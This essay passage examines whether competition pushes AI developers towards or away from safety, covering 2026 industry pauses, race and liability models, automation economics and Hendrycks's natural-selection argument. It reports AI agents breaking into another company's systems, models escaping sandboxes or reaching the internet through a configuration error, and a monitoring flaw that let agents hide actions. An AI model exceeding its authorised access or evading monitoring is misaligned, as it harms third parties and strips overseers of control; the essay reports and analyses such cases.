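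Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and adopt new tools most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a hospital won't let an AI system prescribe drugs until someone has shown that it works, so the developer needs a reliable system to make the sale. Accidents also cost money. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis the year after they lost their Californian permits because of an accident. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, stayed in business.

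Some safety work also makes products better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on human ratings, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Alignment researchers had helped develop the method, and soon every major chatbot used it. In Price's terms, buyers selected for following instructions, and some safety came with it. But training on ratings also produced ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, so buyers' approval is not a reliable guide to safety.

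Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies raced to the bottom on safety because the harm fell on others and buyers couldn't judge the danger. Regulation ended those races by making companies pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the race models mainly in worrying more about careless deployment than about who builds the most capable model first. They think regulators can deal with deployment industry by industry.

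How strongly competition encourages safety depends largely on whom an accident harms. An agent that deletes its user's files gives that user a reason to switch. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a security evaluation in July 2026, the victim was not the customer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers, since the Axios report mentioned earlier put OpenAI's annual revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. However, big customers may take longer than two months to leave.

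There is little direct evidence that customers pay for this second kind of safety. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, but it warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning shows only that Anthropic could not rule out these effects.

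Employees may reward safety more than customers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described how Anthropic, the company he runs, tries to start a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He wrote that customers have the same effect only "sometimes". Few people can build frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), so their preferences have unusual influence on developers.

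Amodei was describing his own company's strategy, and he gave no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they report back to. He also objects that Anthropic runs this race by racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which draws its rivals into both races. Amodei admitted that a company can pull others along more strongly when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

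### The pauses of 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-team model leads to much the same conclusion, since a team with no lead over its rival cannot take safety precautions without falling behind.

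According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate pause. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

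OpenAI then slowed down anyway. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to the training that prepares new models for release. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry that August to racing drivers behind a safety car, although no formal agreement required companies to keep to a slower pace.

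Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the day as startling. Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and running its most capable models for research. According to The Wall Street Journal, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

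OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). During the pause, it had its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

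Anthropic went public in November, raising $81 billion. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could get longer if safety work went badly. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 other employees (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

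The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. By early December, Congress had passed none of this into law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

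### Why developers paused

These pauses show that leading developers have some room to slow down. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic had recently raised enough money to survive a much longer one. But the delay slows progress less than its length suggests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks of the year would still make nearly 1.8 times as much as in the previous year. Anthropic would lose less than that because it has kept smaller research projects going.

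Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but the rise is hard to interpret because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic's prospectus had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors may have learned little from the essay. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company can check the original November date, and that Anthropic released new versions of its products on 9 November as usual.

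Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape and Anthropic's six-week delay did not, so fear of liability might explain OpenAI's pauses better than Anthropic's. A simpler explanation for the timing is that agents that keep escaping may damage the developer's own systems next, which gives it reason to stop even if no court could hold it liable. GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

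Developers' calls for rules suggest that they can pause briefly on their own but don't think they can slow down much unless their rivals do too. Anthropic imposed a 14-day wait on itself and asked Congress to impose one of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company would wait if its rivals had to do the same. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

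In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one laboratory can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In his model, three laboratories develop AI from the level of an automated programmer to that of a scientist better than any human. When they race, each puts half its computing power into capability research, they finish in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule limiting research at all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Slowing down alone therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

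Gan takes those risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. If racing is assumed to carry a 25% risk, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%. In his model, customers' choices don't affect the laboratories' payoffs, so the model leaves out the main argument that safety can pay for itself.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules whose fixed costs they can afford and small ones can't. This is a fair worry about compulsory audits and risk assessments, which cost a start-up a larger share of its revenue. It applies less well to the waiting period, which falls on the companies training frontier models. A company may also want a rule both to escape a race and to burden smaller rivals, and outsiders can't tell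 from its public statements how much each motive matters.

Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### What would change the payoffs

Armstrong and colleagues' model can show what liability would do. Suppose that a team whose AI causes a disaster must pay damages *D*, measured against a prize of 1. Overtaking the leader then becomes riskier for the follower, and the most safety the leader can afford rises to

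$$s = \frac{\Delta + D(1+\Delta)}{e + D}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 1, damages equal to the prize raise the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.8. The lead hasn't grown, but the follower now has more to lose by cutting corners.

Legal liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, making them ten times larger adds no deterrence. Compulsory insurance would raise this limit if insurers could price the risk. Lawsuits are better suited to smaller harms, such as a break-in at another company, because the victims can identify themselves and the developer can afford to pay.

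Audits do little to change a company's behavior if failing one means losing only current sales. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, those sales are worth 4 a round and the prize for winning is worth 100, so the chance of being caught hardly affects what teams do. An audit matters more if the auditor can stop a training run or a release, because the company could then lose the prize. Amodei has suggested giving the government that power.

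Existing law is much milder. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A national speed limit would change far more, because a developer could slow down knowing its American rivals had to do the same.

A law that bound every American developer would not end the race with China. The developers would become something like a single team, and Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement.

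Such an agreement would need a common measure of progress. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and has published its own progress on it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Publishing progress could backfire if no agreement follows, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. In Gan's model, by contrast, laboratories that immediately publish every discovery slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead.

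A company's legal structure can change what it values. Anthropic's trust and founders' share, described earlier, make it easier for the company to give up profit, though investors' demand for growth still limits how much. In the two-team race, however, the leader's goodwill doesn't help. The follower's *e* limits the leader's safety, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. A public-spirited charter would therefore do the most good at a company running a close second. This is roughly the opposite of Amodei's view that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but his argument relies on rivals imitating good practice, which the model doesn't include.

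The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, changes few of these payoffs. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if the industry responded by raising safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The same safety effort under a common speed limit would cut the chance to 4%.

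The accord might still raise the expected damages in a lawsuit. Courts often look at an industry's own standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and a developer that ignored its auditor's warning would have trouble defending itself. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so a victim might have to sue before finding out what the auditor said.

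## Whether competition forces AI that replaces workers

Competition also puts pressure on the companies that buy AI. A firm that keeps its staff may lose business to rivals that replace theirs with cheaper machines, even if none of the firms wanted layoffs. The strength of this pressure depends on how much machines cost compared with workers, which taxes, wages and research can all change.

### When a machine is cheaper

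Most jobs combine many tasks, and a firm can automate some of them while people do the rest. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, assume that for any task a machine can do, a firm chooses whichever is cheaper per unit of output. If an hour of labour costs *w* and yields γ<sub>l</sub> units, and an hour of machine time costs *r* and yields γ<sub>k</sub> units, the firm automates the task when

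$$\frac{r}{\gamma_k} < \frac{w}{\gamma_l}$$

A machine can replace a worker without being as good at the job. For example, one that works half as fast still replaces the worker if it costs less than half as much per hour.

Automation can be profitable for a firm while adding little to the economy's output. Suppose a company's support staff answer a million enquiries a year at a cost of $5 each, and an AI system can answer them equally well for $4.50, including the cost of correcting its mistakes. The company saves $500,000 a year by switching, and its customers get the same million answers.

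Whether the economy produces more then depends on what the former staff do next. The switch frees labour worth $5 million, but it uses $4.5 million of chips, electricity and engineers' time that could have produced something else. If the staff find equally productive jobs, total output rises by $500,000. If their new jobs pay 20% less because they produce 20% less, their work is worth only $4 million, and total output falls by $500,000 although the company is richer. Let *w* and *c* now be the cost of one answer from a person and from the AI, and let η be the fraction of their former pay that displaced workers earn elsewhere. Then

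$$\text{the firm automates if } c < w, \qquad \text{but output rises only if } c < \eta w$$

If the AI cost 50 cents per answer, output would rise by $3.5 million even with the 20% pay cut. The risk is greatest with AI that is only slightly cheaper than people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation because it displaces workers without making production much more efficient.

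Workers as a group can lose even when output rises. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the share of output paid in wages equals the share of tasks that people do. If the share done by machines rises from 30% to 40%, total wages fall unless output grows by at least a sixth.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

A company could instead buy AI that only advises its staff. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued that such systems would lose to agents. A person who must approve every action slows the system down and costs money. He also expected agents to learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing power.

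Requiring a person to approve an AI system's work limits how much of it a company can use. Suppose a system drafts a reply in one minute and a person takes five minutes to check it. One checker can approve at most 12 replies an hour, however fast the system becomes. A company that drops the check can send as many replies as its computers can write.

The check is still worthwhile if it prevents expensive mistakes. Five minutes of a checker's time costs $5 at $60 an hour. If one reply in 100 contains a mistake the checker would catch, the check pays for itself only when the average mistake costs the company more than $500. If the system improves to one such mistake in 1,000 replies, that threshold rises to $5,000. Better AI therefore gives companies a reason to drop human approval from all but their riskiest work. They will drop it too early if the mistakes mostly harm other people.

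Keeping people alert when they check AI's work may also get harder. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable. One likely reason is that when mistakes are rare, an employer can hardly tell a careful checker from one who approves everything.

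Gwern's claim about learning has a more mixed record than his claim about costs. Language models like GPT-4 gained most of their ability by predicting text people had already written, without choosing experiments. Developers then trained such models to act, largely because customers wanted it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns against this development and also attributes it to commercial demand.

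In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much growth an economy would give up by refusing AI agents. He modelled two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only makes people more productive. In the other, agents can replace any worker or researcher, and companies can copy them as needed. Across the simulations, the economy with agents grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6.

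A steady growth gap of 2.6 points would make the economy with agents about 1.7 times as large as the economy with tools after 20 years. Sytsma's average ratio for 2045 is higher, between three and four, because growth explodes in some simulations. Much of the gap follows from how he set up the model, in which human population growth limits the economy with tools but not the one with agents. He also assumes that developers have already solved the safety problems. In about 2% of simulations, the economy with tools grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

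The estimate is still a useful guide to how tempting agents could be. Sytsma calculates that the benefits of doing without agents, including safety and stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth.

### The case that full automation is inevitable

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, think people can't prevent full automation or delay it for long. They claim in *The future of AI is already written* that the course of civilisation is "predetermined by hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025).

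They first argue that each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. They also argue that once the prerequisites exist, someone soon takes the next step. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

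Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact with each other have developed similar technologies. When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The last step of the argument is about incentives. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly assist workers while its abilities are limited. In the long run, they expect systems that replace workers to be far more competitive in almost every job, and any country that refuses them to fall far behind.

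Cases like Hall and Héroult are good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But both men drew on similar science and lived in industrial economies with demand for the metal, so their independent discoveries don't show what would have happened under different prices or laws. A tax on every company that automates could change a great deal, even though an engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize may change very little. The record of inventions is also biased, because it omits technologies that people could have developed but never did.

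In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He points out that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but not on carts. Historians often attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The example shows that a society can leave a useful invention unused for centuries. It is weaker evidence about societies whose rivals use the invention, and carts came to Mexico with the Spanish conquest.

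Drago's more serious objection is that the theory can be made to fit any outcome. If people develop a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, either it offered no such advantage or not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues partly commit themselves by predicting that attempts to ban a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Testing this prediction would require deciding which technologies qualify before knowing whether they were developed.

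In *Making AI Inevitable*, published before the Mechanize essay, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace such claims to assumptions about history that technical expertise cannot settle. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. More recently, Ray Kurzweil has argued that each technology levels off but the sequence of technologies keeps accelerating.

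Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but use in the United States has since reached about 92%. A good fit to past data is weak evidence of where a trend will stop, whether or not the forecaster expects a plateau.

Fisher and Severini also think that anyone predicting artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) must explain how a machine could be truly intelligent. This objection matters less for jobs than for philosophy, because the automation condition doesn't include intelligence. An employer who can get the same work for less money doesn't need to decide whether the machine understands it.

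Their most useful point is that believing full automation is inevitable can help to bring it about. A company that thinks its rivals will soon automate everything has more reason to rush, and when it does, its rivals become convinced too. Drago emphasizes that the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. He has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of a company that builds AI models for individual people to control.

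### Technologies that people delayed or redirected

The two sides discuss many of the same historical cases but disagree about what they show.

| Technology | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New construction nearly stopped in the United States | Coal, gas and other sources could replace it |
| Human cloning | Nobody has developed it, although it has been feasible for about a generation | Any competitive advantage would take decades to appear |
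| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports in the early nineteenth century, but the designs got out | Smugglers could profit from them |
| Strong encryption | American restrictions in the 1990s collapsed within five years | The software spread over the internet |
| Renewable energy | Governments paid for it before it could compete | Production at scale then made it much cheaper |

Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because it had substitutes, and that nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is as powerful. But only nine of the many countries that could build nuclear weapons have them. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection didn't stop the first countries from building nuclear weapons, but they have kept most others from acquiring them, despite the overwhelming military advantage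 they give.

AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in some ways, because anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes, whereas inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants. But training the most capable models requires huge data centres, which are difficult to hide, so an agreement could limit the training of the most advanced systems more easily than the use of existing ones.

Renewable energy is Drago's best example, because people created the substitute on purpose. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Subsidies paid for more production, and experience making panels lowered their cost. So policy partly determines whether a technology has a good substitute. He hopes that AI that helps people do their work could go through a similar learning process, since individual customers outnumber large employers and often adopt products faster.

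The comparison has a weakness, though. A solar panel supplies the same electricity as the coal plant it replaces, so the customer loses nothing by switching. An employer who uses AI to assist a worker still pays the worker's wage, which automation would remove. Assistance can win if people and machines together do better work than machines alone, or if customers will pay extra to deal with a person. Cheaper models alone don't give it an advantage, because the same models can go into systems that replace people.

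Drago also expects workers to create a large market for tools that keep them employable. But they would have less to spend as they lost their jobs, and he concedes that this market might disappear if AI replaced too many people first. Like Barnett and colleagues, he thinks timing matters, but he wants to use the time to build an alternative.

Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation, so they could still say they were right if it arrived in 2150 instead of 2050. But a delay of 25 years would let someone who is 45 today reach retirement before losing a job to AI, and it would give younger people time to train for other work. A delay could also change the result, because a technology's effects depend on the society that adopts it. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much greater effects in Europe, where a printer needed only a few dozen letters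 instead of thousands of characters. A society that automated slowly could change its taxes, pensions and ownership of companies before most people depended on them.

### Taxes, research goals and bargaining power

Economists who think people can steer technology also start by comparing costs, and they point out that governments and employers determine many of those costs.

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that companies had put too much effort into automating existing tasks and too little into creating new ones for people. They partly blamed the American tax system, which favours capital over labour. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour but only 5% to the cost of machines, a firm saves money by automating even when the machine costs up to 19% more than the worker before tax. In the customer support example, an AI system costing $5.90 per answer would replace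 staff costing $5, and the economy would lose 90 cents on each answer even if every former employee found equally productive work.

Researchers' goals also affect whether AI replaces workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the field was too interested in machines that imitate people, a goal associated with Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A machine that does what a worker does competes with that worker and weakens their bargaining position, while one that does something nobody could do before can make their labour more valuable. Brynjolfsson imagined an inventor automating all the work of ancient Greece, which would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery and leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

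The thought experiment works less well for AI that can do research, since such a system might invent the vaccine itself. Barnett and colleagues expect this and count it among the main benefits of full automation. Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power still applies, because the inventions would belong to whoever owned the machines. A later section covers what happens to people's influence when nobody needs their labour.

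Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have asked when governments should steer technology and when they should redistribute the income it produces. In their analysis, steering is more valuable when the welfare system is inefficient. As technology lowers the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises at first, but past a certain point it falls and redistribution becomes the better policy. Protecting jobs at great expense makes little sense once machines can do almost everything people can do more cheaply.

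Workers' bargaining power also affects whether a firm automates. If a union wins redundancy pay equivalent to 60 cents per answer, the support company in the example will keep its staff, because replacing them would save only 50 cents per answer. But if AI costs 50 cents per answer, the company still saves $3.90 after redundancy pay, so it will automate. A tax on automation works the same way. Modest policies can therefore prevent so-so automation, where prevention also does the economy the least harm, but they can't save many jobs once AI is very cheap.

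As AI gets cheaper, a country has to give up more output to keep people in the same jobs, and firms in countries without a tax on automation can undercut its firms. This is a better argument for the Mechanize prediction than the history of the telephone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who favour such a tax, suggest international coordination or border charges like those in climate policy, so that companies don't automate abroad instead.

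### Layoffs and lost customers

Layoffs also leave workers with less to spend on other firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an industry in which every firm can foresee this and automates anyway.

Each of *N* firms saves *s* = *w* − *c* when AI takes over a task. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

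$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

The firm that automates loses only ℓ/*N*, because the rest of the lost sales falls on its rivals. Automation gets harder as a firm moves from easy tasks to difficult ones, at a rate *k*. The share of tasks that each firm automates on its own, and the share that would give all the firms together the most profit, are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

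as long as both lie between 0 and 1. Take one of their numerical examples, in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. With *k* equal to the wage, the formulas give these results:

| | Tasks automated | Change in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
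| Firms act together | 35% | +6.1% | 76% |
| Seven firms act separately | 65% | +1.6% | 55% |
| A very large number of firms act separately | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With seven firms, each would earn more if all of them automated less, but a firm that held back alone would earn less because it would give up its own savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. Firms would therefore break promises of restraint unless someone enforced them. More competition makes this worse because a firm with many rivals bears less of the damage it causes. With enough firms, competition eliminates the whole gain from automation.

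Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested several remedies in the model. A universal basic income supports people's living standards, but it doesn't change how much a firm saves by automating the next task. Neither does a tax on profits, which takes the same proportion whether or not the firm automates. Giving workers shares in their companies narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose, does close it. In the example with seven firms, this tax would be 30% of the wage.

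Their conclusion depends on how much pay displaced workers recover. If retraining raises η to 1, so that workers recover all their pay, firms automate the right amount without a tax. If workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think recoveries above 100% are unlikely soon, because workers in earlier waves of displacement suffered large and lasting losses.

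The basic model also leaves out a benefit to customers, because its measure of loss counts only profits and wages. Each firm produces the same amount however much it automates, and prices fall when people spend less, so buyers get the same goods for less money. The model also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In an extension where they do, the gap is smaller.

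Fornaro and Wolf model the whole economy and reach a less gloomy conclusion. Automation can cause a slump in their model too if policymakers don't respond, because it moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital, who save more. But if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, automation causes a boom. In the medium run, workers can consume more than before, because output grows enough to more than offset their smaller share of it.

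The central bank would have difficulty keeping everyone employed. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall at first. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so inflation has to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may call for interest rates below zero, which a central bank can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which support workers' income and hold down firms' costs. They say they are not predicting a slump.

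These subsidies wouldn't redirect technology in their model because, by assumption, firms always automate as many tasks as the technology allows. The subsidies help people find work in the remaining tasks. In an economy where machines were only slightly cheaper than people, they might also lead some firms not to automate.

### What companies report

Executives have begun to announce the kind of layoffs these models describe. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its workforce of about 10,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would come to the same conclusion within a year. An announcement like this doesn't prove that AI took over the work, since investors may prefer this explanation to hearing that the company had hired too many people.

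Surveys suggest a slower change. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at about 22%.

AI that mainly answers questions is still more widespread than AI that acts. About 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up chatbots, compared with roughly 20% each for agents and coding agents. This fits Drago's view that assistance is more useful today. It fits the Mechanize view equally well, because Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to assist people until it can replace them. The figures also don't show whether employees ask chatbots for advice or hand them entire tasks, and employers may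 respond to either by hiring fewer people.

Far fewer organisations have cut jobs because of AI than expected to. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would reduce employment at their organisations over the following year, but only about 16% reported a reduction when the year was over. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. These figures count organisations, not jobs, so a large company that cuts thousands of posts counts the same as a small one that cuts two.

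Eighty percent of respondents also said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. About 6% both credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant. Around 20% said operating costs, including the price of tokens, had limited their use of AI.

Profits can stay flat even when AI raises productivity, because companies may pass the savings on to customers when their rivals have the same tools. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with a very large number of firms, profits don't rise even though AI takes over 70% of tasks. Employees may also spend the time they save on work that brings in no revenue, or overestimate how much time they save.

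The survey can't separate these explanations. It relies on people's own reports, and more than two thirds of those who described their use of AI at work were executives or senior managers. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, although the flat profit figure does little to promote it. Companies that got the most from AI tended to redesign how they worked instead of adding it to existing routines. Redesign takes time, and in the model of layoffs it would appear as a high *k*, which slows automation even when each answer or line of code is cheap.

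If competition were forcing firms to automate against their own interests, one of the clearer signs would be falling profits in an industry with mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this pattern in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many firms are automating similar work at the same time. They accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show. To find out whether firms can afford to keep their workers, researchers would also have to check whether firms that kept their staff lost customers to rivals that cut theirs.

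## Whether competition produces selfish AI

Competition could change how AI systems treat people as well as how many people they replace. If companies keep choosing the systems that get the best results, and systems with fewer scruples get better results, then unscrupulous systems will spread even if nobody wants them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that this will happen.

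### The case from natural selection

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues from three premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another, inherit traits from earlier systems and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between militaries makes selection strong, perhaps strong enough to outweigh developers' efforts at safety.
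3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the circumstances that favour altruism in nature won't hold between AI and people.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably act against human interests, though he allows that worldwide coordination could prevent it.

In the evolutionary sense used here, behaviour is selfish if it spreads the information of whatever behaves that way, often at the expense of others. It requires no motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow them both. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Neither the fluke nor the lion knows about its genes. By the same standard, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish, even if it did what its owner asked.

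To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines a company that at first checks everything its AI does. After months without having to correct the AI, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the AI vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business. AI generations can also be very short, so selection could act many times within a few years.

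He finds evidence in the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go two decades later, was more capable and versatile but much harder to understand. Language models later had abilities that their makers had neither wanted nor expected, such as explaining how to build a bomb. At each step, researchers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. This supports the claim that competition can reduce people's understanding of the systems they use, but it doesn't show that those systems became selfish.

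To support the third premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and sometimes more, so it should do at least as well. But this assumes nobody else reacts to the difference. A company may want an agent that won't falsify its accounts, just as it wants an honest bookkeeper, and other companies may refuse to deal with an agent known to cheat.

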